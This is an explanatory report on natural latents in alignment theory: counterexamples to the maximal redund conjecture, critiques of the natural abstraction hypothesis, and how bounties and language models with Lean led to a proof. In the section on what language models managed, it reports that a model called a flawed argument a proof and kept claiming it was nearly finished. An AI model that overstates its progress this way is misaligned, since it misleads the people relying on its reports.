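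Maximality requires H(Ai|Ω) ≤ Cε, which also keeps the mediation error for the pair at most Cε. If p is small enough, Cε is less than 1 − h(p), and the redundancy errors for each pair exceed some positive minimum. With enough pairs, the total exceeds any given multiple of ε. The 2025 sketch is therefore correct, and the conjecture is false.

For example, suppose the two bits in each pair disagree 1% of the time, so that ε is 0.081 bits, and allow errors of 3ε. If Ω is maximal, any bit of X1 can be guessed from it with an error rate of at most 12%. By symmetry and convexity, the guess with the smallest total redundancy error is a coin flip when the two bits disagree, and is equally accurate for 0s and 1s when they agree. Its two redundancy errors add up to about 0.012 bits per pair. With 50 pairs the sum is about 0.6 bits, but the conjecture would allow only 0.48. With 1,000 pairs, at least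 one of Ω's redundancy errors must be about 74ε.

This counterexample rules out any bound on the error of Ω that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with it, whether a constant multiple of ε or a weaker bound such as √ε. Adding pairs while keeping p fixed makes the error as large as one likes without changing ε.

### A string that is sometimes erased

In 2026 Grisha Pochuev posted a second counterexample, with a preprint and code. X1 is a string of n random bits. X2 is a copy of X1, except that with probability ε the whole copy is erased and X2 shows only that it was erased.

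X1 determines every bit of the string, and X2 leaves a given bit uncertain only when X2 is erased, so each bit is a redund with an error of exactly ε. The whole string has an error of nε, because an erasure removes all n bits at once. Pochuev argued that a maximal redund must retain information about all n bits even when X2 is erased, and that this requires an error of order nε. The argument does not use the requirement that the observables nearly determine Ω, so the conjecture would still fail without it.

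How quickly the conjecture fails depends on how n and ε are related. Suppose first that the maximality error must be less than ε, say ε/2. Then Ω must still reveal at least half a bit about each of the n bits after an erasure. Erasures occur with probability ε, so the error I(Ω;X1|X2) is at least nε/2 for all n and ε.

But the bounty allowed 2ε or 3ε, and then a copy of X2 is good enough. It is maximal to within ε, and its only redundancy error is the uncertainty about whether an erasure happened. The two obvious choices compare as follows:

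| Ω | Private information from X1 | Private information from X2 | Maximality error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X1 | nε | 0 | at most ε |
| Copy of X2 | 0 | h(ε) | at most ε |

For small ε, h(ε) is about ε(log₂(1/ε) + 1.44), which does not depend on n. If erasures happen one time in a million, the error is about 21ε, even for a string of a billion bits. Refuting every constant therefore requires erasures to become rarer as the string gets longer.

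When they do, the counterexample works for any constant C. Suppose that all of Ω's errors are at most Cε.

1. By maximality, someone who sees Ω can guess any given bit of the string with an error rate of at most Cε/2.
2. Since I(Ω;X2|X1) ≤ Cε and erasures have probability ε, the joint distribution of the string and Ω after an erasure has a divergence of at most C bits from their usual joint distribution.
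3. A divergence of C bits can't make a very rare event common. After an erasure, the error rate of the guess is at most about (C + 1)/log₂(2/(Cε)), which approaches zero as ε shrinks.
4. Ω therefore reveals nearly all n bits even after an erasure, which makes I(Ω;X1|X2) close to nε. If n is greater than C, this contradicts the assumption.

A constant of 3 fails for a 100-bit string with one erasure in 2,000. In general, the multiple that Ω needs grows in proportion to the smaller of n and log(1/ε). Pochuev's figure of order nε is correct when erasures are rare enough for the string's length, but not when n grows at a fixed ε.

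The logarithmic factor grows slowly, so even with one erasure in a trillion, a copy of X2 has an error of only 41ε. The example alone would still allow a theorem in which errors are a multiple of ε log(1/ε), but the noisy pairs rule that out too. Pochuev's example is useful for its simplicity, since it needs only one unusual event and Ω's private information is easy to locate. It closely resembles the example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, where an unrelated string occasionally replaces the copy.

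Pochuev asked Wentworth and Lorell for their assessment under the counterexample terms. Neither has replied or announced a payment in that discussion. In August 2026, a reader commenting on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* asked whether there had been any progress on redunds, including any rephrasing of the conjecture. Lorell replied but did not report any.

### The same obstacle in Kolmogorov complexity

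An older result of the same kind concerns individual strings, without probabilities. In *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues call one string simple relative to another if a very short program can compute the first from the second, where the program's length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. They asked whether two strings x and y always have a greatest common part. This would be a string z that is simple relative to both x and y, such that every other string simple relative to both is also simple relative to z.

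They proved that some pairs of strings have no greatest common part. Take n pairs of random blocks, each block n bits long, and select one block from each pair at random. Let x contain all 2n blocks and y only the selected ones. Each selected block is simple relative to both strings, because a program that extracts it only has to specify its position. If a greatest common part z existed, every selected block would have to be simple relative to z. The omitted blocks could not be simple relative to z, because z is simple relative to y, which contains no information about them.

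One could then use z to tell which blocks of x were selected. Since z is simple relative to x, a program of logarithmic length could work out all n random selections from x. This is impossible, because n random choices can't be compressed into a program that short.

The construction also carries over to probabilities. If X1 contains all the blocks and X2 only the selected ones, each selected block is a redund with an error of 1 bit, because someone who sees X1 doesn't know which of two blocks was selected. Together, the selected blocks have an error of n bits. Errors accumulate in the same way in the noisy pairs, where each redund has a small error but their combination does not.

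### Possible repairs

The reader who proposed the noisy pairs also suggested several repairs. One is to let the error of Ω grow with the amount of shared information it contains. For any variable R, the reader defined this amount as

H(R) − H(R|X) − max[I(R;X1|X2), I(R;X2|X1)],

which is the entropy that remains after one subtracts pure noise and the larger of the two private parts. In both counterexamples, the error of the whole string is n times that of a single bit, but the string also contains n times as much shared information. Relative to its content, it is as good a redund as any of its parts.

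A limit of ε multiplied by the shared information would be a product of two quantities in bits, so its meaning would depend on the unit used to measure information. The reader's more general proposal avoids this by replacing ε with a fraction. A variable would count as a redund if a large enough fraction of its entropy was shared information, so larger redunds could contain more private information.

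This version fails if the maximality condition stays as it was. Suppose X1 and X2 share 1,000 random bits, and X1 has another 10,000 private bits. The shared bits together with any ten private ones are 99% shared, so every such combination counts as a redund. An Ω containing every redund would need all 10,000 private bits, and only 9% of it would be shared. Letting the maximality error grow with the shared information too could avoid this. The 1,000 shared bits would then qualify as Ω, although they miss ten bits of each redund. Neither the bounty post nor its discussion contains a precise conjecture of this form, and it is unclear whether one would be true.

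The reader also suggested keeping the conjecture but restricting it to variables structured roughly like sparse hierarchical graphs, a structure the reader expected real physical systems to have. The restriction would exclude some artificial examples, but many independent noisy pairs are not especially unusual. Two cameras recording the same scene with independent noise in each pixel produce similar data, so anyone proposing the restriction would have to explain why such data does not count.

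One restricted version is already a theorem. Suppose X1 and X2 have a stochastic natural latent with error at most ε. Since the first conjecture holds with a constant below 7, there is a function Γ of the observables with a total deterministic error of less than 21ε. For any redund R with error at most ε,

I(R;X|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + I(R;X1|X2) + I(R;X2|X1) < 23ε.

So Γ is a maximal redund, with errors a constant multiple of ε. The original conjecture can fail only for observables whose best natural latent is much worse than their individual redunds, as it is for a large collection of noisy pairs.

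## What the results are worth to the natural abstraction hypothesis

Every theorem so far is conditional. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. If a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one. For the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold, the physical world must also contain many good natural latents, and people and trained networks must use them, but no proof can establish either condition. One critic of the hypothesis accepts the mathematics as a genuine contribution and disputes only the step from defining the property to expecting important features of reality to have it.

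Suppose an experiment finds variables inside a network that make two parts of the data independent, and either part determines a certain human concept, but the variables do not determine the concept. This would mean that a premise of the translation theorem was false, perhaps because the network and the person make different predictions. It would not refute the theorem. The failure of the maximal redund conjecture does not count against the hypothesis either, since translation requires a natural latent, not a largest redund.

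### What translation would make possible

Many interpretability researchers look for a simpler circuit that does the same computation as a neural network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that most of the value for alignment is in a harder task, matching a network's internal variables to things in the world that people also have concepts for. In the network that predicts rolls of a biased die, for example, a researcher could look for activations that make two batches of rolls independent and can be estimated from either batch alone. By the translation theorems, those activations would be equivalent to the bias, up to small errors and noise.

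In the most detailed critique, published in 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted that interpretability was missing this tool. They argued that researchers understand a network's inputs, so they can trace how the network transforms them and test guesses about what each activation means. Wentworth replied that if inputs and circuits were enough, interpretability would already be solved, because a neural network is itself a circuit. Wentworth thought the method had worked only for small pieces such as edge detectors.

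The other main application is learning human values. An AI system that pursues human goals needs counterparts of the latents people care about. It also has to connect its own goals to them, not just keep track of what humans mean by a word like "friend".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, gives a physical argument for expecting such counterparts. Someone who wants to predict the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time could simulate the whole box, given near-perfect knowledge of the initial state and enough computing power. Without these, even a superintelligence can do no better than a standard distribution that depends on the average energy per particle. No slightly cleverer concept than energy improves the prediction. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are at least somewhat like energy in this respect.

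### Two reviews from before natural latents

Soares shared that hope but, after studying Wentworth's work, called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". His review appeared in 2023, shortly after the critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner and several months before the first post on natural latents. Some of its objections therefore concern mathematics that Wentworth and Lorell have since replaced.

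One of these was about a theorem on the information that survives when variables in a collection are repeatedly redrawn, one at a time, given all the others. The theorem held only for infinitely many variables, and a theory of windows has to work with finitely many windows. Soares also found an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones, so the theorem did not even approximately describe large finite collections. Chan, Lang and Jenner had a similar complaint about the Telephone Theorem, that an infinite limit discards information such as a gear's rotation speed, which matters to someone standing nearby even though noise erases it at a great enough distance.

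Natural latents answer this objection because they need only two observables and the theorems give explicit bounds in bits. In their first post on the subject, Wentworth and Lorell called the handling of approximation a major piece that had been missing.

Soares's other main objection still applies. Wentworth had extended the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result that if a short summary of the data contains everything relevant to some underlying parameters, then the data must follow a distribution with a particular simple form. Soares thought the interesting question was why short summaries exist at all, so assuming one came close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". The newer theorems don't close it, because they also start from a latent that already meets the conditions.

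Chan, Lang and Jenner added that information theory does not account for how a mind encodes what it knows. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of Alice's that could in principle be decrypted, H(ΛA|ΛB) would be zero even if no computer could ever decrypt it in practice. Wentworth agreed and said that encoding had been the main focus of recent work. But the 2025 and 2026 theorems still measure every error as an entropy, a mutual information or a divergence, so they do not address encoding.

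The three critics also objected to Wentworth's confidence in calling the core theory "80% nailed down" when no theorem showed that distant parts of the world have short summaries. Wentworth admitted to being overexcited on that point, but defended informal proofs as a way to avoid formalizing the wrong definitions too early. The history of the first bounty gives the critics some support on informal proofs, since the withdrawn proof depended on an approximation that a fully formal argument would have had to justify.

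### Who decides what X1 and X2 are?

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to divide the data in the same way. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* uses the columns of a spreadsheet as this division. The world has no predefined division, and dividing the data differently can remove a natural latent entirely.

Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with two particles that are always on the same side of a line. For example, suppose the positions are X1 = S + N1 and X2 = S + N2, where S is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and N1 and N2 are independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.25. Either position reveals S almost perfectly, and the positions are independent given S, so S is a very good natural latent that carries one bit. A physicist might instead describe the particles by their average position, S + (N1 + N2)/2, and the difference between their positions, N1 − N2. These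 are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent for them.

Wentworth answered that physics favours one division. Influences travel locally, so an agent's senses deliver data about separate patches of space and time, and a reasonable agent would not start with variables that mix distant patches. One critic remained tentatively sceptical, because physicists often use the centre of mass. Locality probably settles many cases, such as two distant chunks of gas, but it is less clear that it settles what counts as one observation of a friendship or a market.

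Some concepts also don't fit the redundancy condition easily. One reader of the critique asked where to find the number three among a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, since no single object reveals how many there are. Soares raised the problem of circularity, asking how "window" could mean whatever one can infer from other windows when one needs the concept to know which objects to examine. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's conceptual introduction had a related worry about starting with dogs and working backwards. The reader noted that thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy.

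### When predictions almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell themselves found one of the most serious weaknesses. The translation theorem requires the two reasoners to make identical predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that even small differences can cause large errors.

Alice uses the earlier model, in which X2 is a copy of X1, a string of a million random bits, except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the strings are unrelated. Bob's model reverses the probabilities, so the strings are unrelated except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that X2 is a copy. A copy of X1 is a natural latent in Alice's model and a constant is a natural latent in Bob's, each with an error of about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models is about 50 bits in either direction, but Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. With longer strings, the difference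 between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence between the models.

A disagreement of 50 bits is arguably large. A single pair of strings would shift the odds between the two models by a factor of about a quadrillion, so Alice and Bob could not both keep their models for long. Readers of the post also questioned whether stability is desirable. A scientific paper's abstract contains few bits, but it can rightly change how a researcher divides up a whole subject.

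A much smaller disagreement can also produce a large error. Suppose Bob agrees with Alice except that he expects unrelated strings 0.1% of the time. The divergence between their models is then below 0.05 bits in either direction, but the error of Alice's latent, the copy of X1, rises from a billionth of a bit under her model to about 1,000 bits under Bob's.

In these examples, a different choice of latent solves the problem. Let Γ be the common string when X1 and X2 match, and blank when they don't. In the original example, Γ is a deterministic natural latent under both models, with errors below a ten-trillionth of a bit. Alice expects a string and Bob expects a blank, but they agree about what each value would mean. In the 0.1% version, Γ's errors under Bob's model are about 0.01 bits.

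Wentworth and Lorell found a similar solution by resampling each observable given the other and using the results as the latent. In the original example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what each value implies about the strings differs by only about 100 bits on average. At first they did not know whether this would generalize. In July 2024 they added a bound that holds for any two distributions, though they called it mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of observables grows. They have also considered measuring the difference between models in another way, or having both agents look for latents of a single true distribution.

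### Shared concepts or shared training data?

Trained networks often resemble each other internally, which may seem to support the natural abstraction hypothesis directly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives and types of data are converging on one statistical model of reality.

The critic who accepted the mathematics of natural latents has a more modest explanation for the similarities between networks. Today's networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, and they share many built-in preferences for simple solutions. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people designed the instruments too and chose where to point them. The critic also thinks the best-known similarities are the least surprising. Edge detectors are a near-optimal way to encode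 small image patches, so different networks should learn them. There is much less evidence that networks converge on "dog" in the same way.

The evidence that Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed was mixed. Image networks often learn similar features, and researchers can often align the internal representations of separate networks. But in a 2023 study, networks trained on the multiplication rules of mathematical groups learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

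Shared data helps satisfy the translation theorem's assumption that two reasoners agree about some observables, since training on human data is one way to produce that agreement. If an AI system uses the concept of a tree only because it has seen people's photographs, people may still be able to refer to trees when they instruct it. The critic's argument matters more for the claim that many kinds of minds would converge on the same concepts, including systems that learned mostly from other kinds of data.

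One reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that tell humans very little. The reply was that the two agents need to agree only about some part of the world, and can have different sources and views about everything else. The argument still holds for concepts that people can ground in the shared part, but it doesn't give them access to concepts that the AI system forms from the rest.

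### Condensation, a rival account

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is also meant to explain when two reasoners must have matching latents. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, describes it using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of a visitor's questions. In a good library, the total amount of text fetched is as small as possible.

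For example, let X1 and X2 be strings of 10 random bits that have 4 bits in common. The clerk has to fetch at least 10 bits for a question about one string and 16 for a question about both. Three libraries compare as follows, in bits:

| Notebooks | Fetched for X1 | Fetched for X2 | Fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with everything | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One complete notebook per string | 10 | 10 | 20 |
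| One shared notebook, two private ones | 10 | 10 | 16 |

Only the last library is optimal for every visitor, and its shared notebook is the natural latent. Ordinary data compression counts only total length, and by that measure the first library would be good enough. Eisenstat proved that any two near-optimal libraries approximately correspond. According to Kirchner's summary in *Elementary Condensation* (2026), this means there is a right answer to which concepts the data contains.

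Condensation's main advantage over natural latents is that it describes a whole system of concepts, with a place for each subset of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts to require combining several natural latents, and they are still working out how to do that.

But a good condensation may not exist. Let X1 and X2 be fair coins, and let X3 record whether they match. Any one of these contains 1 bit, any two contain 2 bits, and all three also contain 2 bits. An optimal library would need a 1-bit notebook for each pair, which makes 3 bits, so the notebook shared by all three would have to contain −1 bit. Demski also points out that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and considers its rule for fetching notebooks artificial.

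Eisenstat regards Wentworth's approach as too objective and prefers to speak of what agents have in common, without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski notes that the current mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it also picks out a correct set of latents where the conditions hold. Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories start from agreement about a few given variables, such as instrument readings, and derive agreement about abstract concepts. The objection about how to divide the data therefore applies to condensation too.

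It also lacks realistic examples. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, gives one in which each observation combines rolls of several biased dice, and asks for less artificial ones. A visual scene is hard to use as an example because the theorem works best when concepts differ greatly in scale, and a tree and its branches do not. Two good descriptions of a random walk may record its position at different times. Their latents then don't match one to one, although a few latents from one description nearly determine each latent in the other.

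### The missing experiments

Wentworth began the project to test the hypothesis, and in April, September and December 2021 expected to run experiments soon. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that no major test had followed by 2023. Wentworth answered that there had been some simple checks the previous summer on networks that classify handwritten digits. These tested for information that remains relevant at a distance, because the concept of natural latents did not exist yet. Wentworth was reluctant to run larger tests while it was still unclear what to measure.

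No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the mediation and redundancy errors of variables inside a trained network. The nearest thing is a worked example of condensation from March 2026, with 36 artificial points in a plane. The points form four clusters in two groups, and all the clusters have the same general shape. The example compares three ways to model them:

- A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones is optimal for questions about the first few points, but very inefficient for questions about a few late ones.
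- A neural network that generates all 36 points from a single block of random numbers scores well only for questions about all of them.
- A model with separate latents for the shape, the groups and the clusters comes close to the optimum for most sets of points.

The scoring rule therefore favours the structure that generated the data. But the third model was built to match that structure, which was already known, so the result is not evidence about what networks learn.

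A real test would be much harder. Entropies are difficult to estimate for thousands of activations, and a small amount of irrelevant detail can spoil a good latent, as the observed frequency of heads did in the coin example.

### How much the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem matters

Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to be foundational for nearly all their later work. One contributor to the discussion of the new proofs did not consider it especially important. (*Why Care About Natural Latents?* also uses the word "foundational", but for natural latents themselves.)

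For the internal development of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell have a good case, since the theorem removes the need for the caveats that came with stochastic latents. Alice can start from a stochastic natural latent with total error S and switch to a deterministic one, Γ. Since the constant is below 7, any mediator ΛB that Bob uses satisfies

H(Γ|ΛB) < I(X1;X2|ΛB) + 7S.

This is a useful guarantee when S is small.

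For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the contributor's view is more convincing. The theorem gives no reason to think that good stochastic latents are common, and none of the objections above depends on the latent being random. In the tiny-mixtures example, Alice's copy of X1 and Bob's constant are both deterministic.

The theorem could still help with tests on data, because stochastic natural latents are easier to search for. But the guarantee is informative only if 7S is smaller than the errors of a constant latent and of a copy of either observable. For example, if two observables share 2 bits and each has at least 2 private bits, the guarantee is informative only if the search finds a latent with a total error below about 0.29 bits.

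## Whether the bounties drew outsiders and automated provers

The contributor who thought the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem was not especially important still spent many language-model tokens on it, though little personal time, and called it a fun challenge. So a precise public problem can attract work even from people who expect little from the answer. It is harder to judge whether this happens often enough to help alignment theory. The two bounties involve one pair of authors, two conjectures and a fairly small group of readers, so they offer hints about which factors matter but too little data to measure their effects.

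An outsider here means anyone who did not develop the theory with Wentworth and Lorell. Harwood and Gillen count as outsiders, although they were already interested enough in natural latents to start a project on them.

### Who did what

| Date | Person | Known link to Wentworth and Lorell | Tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Reader who grouped latent values into small balls | Bounty discussion | By hand; Gemini | Unfinished proof sketch, first conjecture |
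| Spring 2025 | Reader with the exclusive-or example | Bounty discussion | Own code; o3 and Claude Opus 4 | Hard test case, first conjecture |
| 2025 | Reader with the noisy pairs | Bounty discussion; had worked on a similar problem | By hand; o3 | Correct sketch of a counterexample, second conjecture |
| August 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell | – | By hand; numerical search | Invalid proof, first conjecture |
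| October 2025 | Gillen and Harwood | Comments on earlier posts | SymPy | Flaw in that proof |
| Autumn 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell | – | A language model | Proof of one lemma |
| January 2026 | Harwood and Gillen | Public exchanges about the flaw | Mathematica; automated search | Nearly complete proof for balanced bits |
| 2026 | Grisha Pochuev | None known | Own code | Second counterexample, second conjecture |
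| Before 11 August 2026 | Reader working with Claude Fable | Private messages | Claude Fable | Abandoned proof attempt, first conjecture |
| August 2026 | Lorell | – | Several language models; Lean | First valid proof, first conjecture |
| August 2026 | Reader with an independent formal statement | None known | Lean; comparator | Independent check of Lorell's proof |
| From August 2026 | Several contributors | Mostly none known | Language models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6; Lean | Smaller constants, lower bounds, more observables |

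Most of these people appear only in online discussions, and some rows may describe the same person. The connections listed are only those visible in the comments, so some people may have known Wentworth or Lorell in other ways.

The two announcements together offered up to $1,000. Neither discussion mentions a payment. When Wentworth and Lorell closed the first bounty in August 2025, they wrote that they would accept the $500 themselves as a bonus. After their proof failed, they added "Nope, nevermind" but didn't explain whether outsiders could win the money again. Under the second bounty, they may choose to make a partial payment for a counterexample. The reader with the noisy pairs didn't ask for one, and no one has publicly answered Pochuev's request.

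The only other money on record came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. It paid for Harwood's share of the work in the January 2026 post.

### The Dovetail project

The clearest case of a bounty drawing in outsiders is Harwood and Gillen's project at Dovetail. During the first bounty, Wentworth and Lorell posted an inequality for anyone working on the problem and tagged two readers, one of them Harwood. Harwood therefore knew of the problem well before the flaw was discovered.

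Harwood and Gillen started the project to get experience with proofs about natural latents, and planned to try for the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project began, so Harwood and Gillen decided to work through it instead, hoping to improve its bound. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days understanding and verifying it. When they reported it, they expected to spend another seven weeks looking for a repair.

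The bounty influenced which problem Harwood and Gillen chose, but it can't explain why they found the flaw. Wentworth and Lorell had already closed the bounty, and nobody had offered money for mistakes in the proof. Harwood and Gillen wanted to improve the bound, which gave them a reason to check every line, and they had enough time to do it.

A public post was enough to get comments, but carefully checking a proof took a dedicated project. One commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* posted a summary they had written for a friend after reading only the post's recap of the problem. Even Gillen, who had called one step of the resampling proof suspicious soon after it appeared, didn't find the mistake until that project. ARIA's funding probably did more than the prize to make the later work possible.

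The project's January post then attracted further help, unconnected to any prize. One reader refuted a lower bound that Harwood and Gillen had hoped to prove. Another offered to run searches on a university supercomputer but warned that they were bad at following through.

### Other signs that posting worked

Wentworth and Lorell at first advised against looking for a latent that is a function of the observables, but changed their minds after a reader questioned their reason in the comments. Lorell's 2026 theorem states its result for this kind of latent. There is no evidence that the exchange influenced the proof, but the original advice would have steered other readers away from the right kind of latent.

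Someone who had already spent a while on much the same problem answered the second bounty with a counterexample, showing that the conjecture was false. The announcement was mainly useful to them because it stated the conjecture precisely, with definite error terms, so they could look for a case that broke it.

The response to Lorell's Lean proof was much faster than anything in 2025. In less than three weeks, contributors reduced the constant from 1771 to 96. Their proofs came with Lean code, so Lorell could check them without reading each argument.

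### What the bounties failed to do

Neither bounty went as planned. Lorell, one of the two people who had posted the first conjecture, proved it almost 16 months later. No outsider had proved it by then, and no idea from the comment threads is known to have been used in the proof. The other conjecture was false. Outsiders mostly found mistakes and counterexamples, checked the final proof, and improved on it.

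The money was also small for the work involved. If Wentworth and Lorell spent 1,000 hours between them during the four months before their failed proof, $500 comes to 50 cents an hour. For Harwood and Gillen, the same sum would be $25 an hour for the first 20 hours alone, not counting the days of verification and months of part-time work that followed. Anyone motivated mainly by money would have had better options, even with a good chance of winning.

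A bounty can also close too early. From 22 August until mid-October 2025, the announcement listed the problem as solved. Harwood and Gillen had already changed their plans because of this, and others may have dropped the problem without mentioning it. The pair's change of plan happened to expose the flaw, but if they had moved on to another open problem, the invalid theorem could have remained in use for much longer.

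People who post a conjecture also have to answer questions about it, and readers deciding whether to spend a week on the problem need those answers early. Under the second bounty, Wentworth and Lorell had to clarify the meaning of "approximately deterministic function" after two people had trouble with it. Another reader asked how hard they expected the problem to be, how hard they had tried to solve it, whether they had any examples, and why the result mattered. By the time they replied, this reader had found most of the answers independently.

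It is also unclear how far outside the field the bounties reached. Both appeared on a forum whose readers already follow alignment research, and most participants knew the background or asked questions that assumed some of it. Pochuev is the most likely to have been a complete newcomer. He introduced himself by name, had no known connection to Wentworth and Lorell, and was the only person in either discussion to ask how a result would count toward the prize.

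### What language models managed

In 2025, language models helped little with the proofs themselves. Gemini could not complete the sketch based on small balls. The reader with the noisy pairs posted an argument by OpenAI's o3 but had not verified it, because they were tired from trying to spot where the model might "slip crap past me".

Models did better at calculation. For the exclusive-or example, o3 and Claude Opus 4 agreed on the sizes of the latents' errors. The reader's explanation contained a false claim about independence, and Wentworth and Lorell, who were tracking how useful models were for research, asked whether a person or a model had made the mistake. The reader had made it, having used models only to write code for the calculations. The reader later confirmed the main comparison with handwritten code.

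In autumn 2025, a language model helped Wentworth and Lorell prove their lemma about forcing a distribution to satisfy the two redundancy diagrams in turn. They described the experience as a "(small) positive update" on how useful models were for their work. The lemma was not enough to repair the failed proof.

One reader then spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable while doing other work. The model produced what it described as a proof with a large constant, much like Lorell's eventual result. The reader didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. For another week the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, repeatedly reporting that it needed only a few more sessions, until the reader gave up. Someone else had been using leftover weekly token allowances on the conjecture, also without success.

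Lorell's proof came after about a month of trying different ways to use language models with Lean. Once the code was public, other people made quick progress with their own models. Claude Fable lowered the constant to 698, GPT-5.6 did most of the work on the extension to more observables, and Claude Opus 5 found the two-bit counterexample to a stronger version of the theorem. The contributor who had proposed that version accepted the counterexample and began looking for a weaker version.

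### Why the proof came in 2026

Improvements in the models best explain the timing. The conjecture had been public since April 2025, and its mathematical content hardly changed. In 2025 the models could help with a single lemma, but by August 2026 they could produce a long proof that nobody had worked out by hand, and several people were getting new results from them within weeks. The founders of Resolution, the nonprofit that Lorell compared with this approach, describe a similar change, citing the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and recent mathematical results by frontier models, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

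But the failed attempt with Claude Fable shows that access to a strong model was not enough. Lorell's attempt differed from it in at least three ways. Lorell spent the month mainly on methods for getting models to state and prove things in Lean, whereas the other reader turned to Lean only after two weeks of informal work. Lorell had also worked on the problem for more than a year and could probably recognize unpromising approaches sooner. And Lorell gave the project more attention than a background task would get. One success and one failure can't show which of these differences was decisive. The other reader's model may even have had a sound argument and lacked only a finished formal version.

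Expertise seems to have mattered less after the first proof. The contributor who obtained the constant of 698 reported spending little personal time on the project, and the models did most of the work. But starting from a complete proof is much easier, so this doesn't show that an inexperienced user could have found the first proof.

A formal statement helped in two ways. During the search, Lean rejected invalid steps, the kind of mistake that had ruined the 2025 proof. Afterwards, the theorem gave contributors a shared goal of lowering a single number, and successful attempts were easy to recognize. This probably explains much of the burst of improvements. The conjecture was already precise enough for mathematicians, but in 2025 people still had to read every proposed proof, and they sometimes missed errors.

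A formal statement alone was not enough either. The reader who later checked Lorell's work had written one before the proof appeared, but it had not yet led to a proof. A public Lean version of the conjecture would probably have achieved little with the models of April 2025, but adding one to an announcement takes little effort with today's models. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes a project called Formal Conjectures that already publishes Lean statements of research problems for people and provers to attempt.

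The prize money explains the least about why people worked on the conjectures. Nobody could expect to be paid for lowering the constant, yet that problem attracted more visible progress than the original offer. Lorell could not win a prize for the proof, since the money was partly Lorell's own. The bounties had one indirect benefit: they required Wentworth and Lorell to specify what they would accept, which kept people from wasting time on trivial answers. But Wentworth and Lorell could have written the same terms without offering money.

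### Other trials on public problems

*A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes a February 2026 trial in which models attempted ten public research-level problems without this sort of formal check. Claude models served as provers, and OpenAI's Codex served as critic and research assistant. The models drafted answers to all ten problems in under two hours. The whole effort took about 55 hours and used 1.76 billion tokens, about 95% of which were repeated context the systems had stored.

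Early in the trial, Corneli regarded all ten problems as solved. After the models reviewed one another's arguments, the final tally was six closed, three partly solved and one dependent on explicit assumptions. Only four of the six closed problems had complete validation records, and the answer to one of the other two covered a restricted version of the question.

Corneli concluded that "generation is fast; trustworthy validation is slow". Reviewers found gaps more reliably when each proof was split into a graph of separate claims than when they read whole drafts. Lean takes this further by checking every inference. Much like Corneli, the reader working with Claude Fable had a complete-looking proof early on, followed by a long series of repairs.

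A solution can also answer a misread question, which formal checking can't prevent. For example, Erdős problem 728, from a public collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was vaguely worded on the website. The first AI solution settled one version, but it was unclear whether that was the version Erdős had intended. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a second AI solution led people to regard the problem as fully resolved. It was the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature.

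An "open" label can be misleading too, because the problem may already have been solved. *From Solvers to Research* describes a trial on the same collection that dealt with 13 problems. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and for the other eight the useful work was finding solutions already in the literature.

Both kinds of error were less likely with the natural latent problems. Wentworth and Lorell were available to explain what they meant, and they knew from trying hard to prove the first conjecture that it was not easy. Even so, the contributor who extended the theorem to many observables at first approved formal definitions for the wrong kind of redundancy.

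### Resolution's larger bet on automation

Resolution is a much larger attempt to produce alignment theory through automated research. It launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founding team includes Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured position in mathematics for alignment research. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, at least 100,000 times the two bounties combined. If the early work goes well, they want to be ready to raise at least ten times as much, mostly because heavy use of models is expensive.

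The founders favor a single large organization because researchers from different areas can use one another's partial results, and because it can afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their strongest models. A bounty offers neither advantage. Contributors to the natural latent proofs used whatever models they could get and coordinated through comments and shared code. That was enough for one well-defined theorem, but it would be less suitable for research that requires restricted models or years of shared context.

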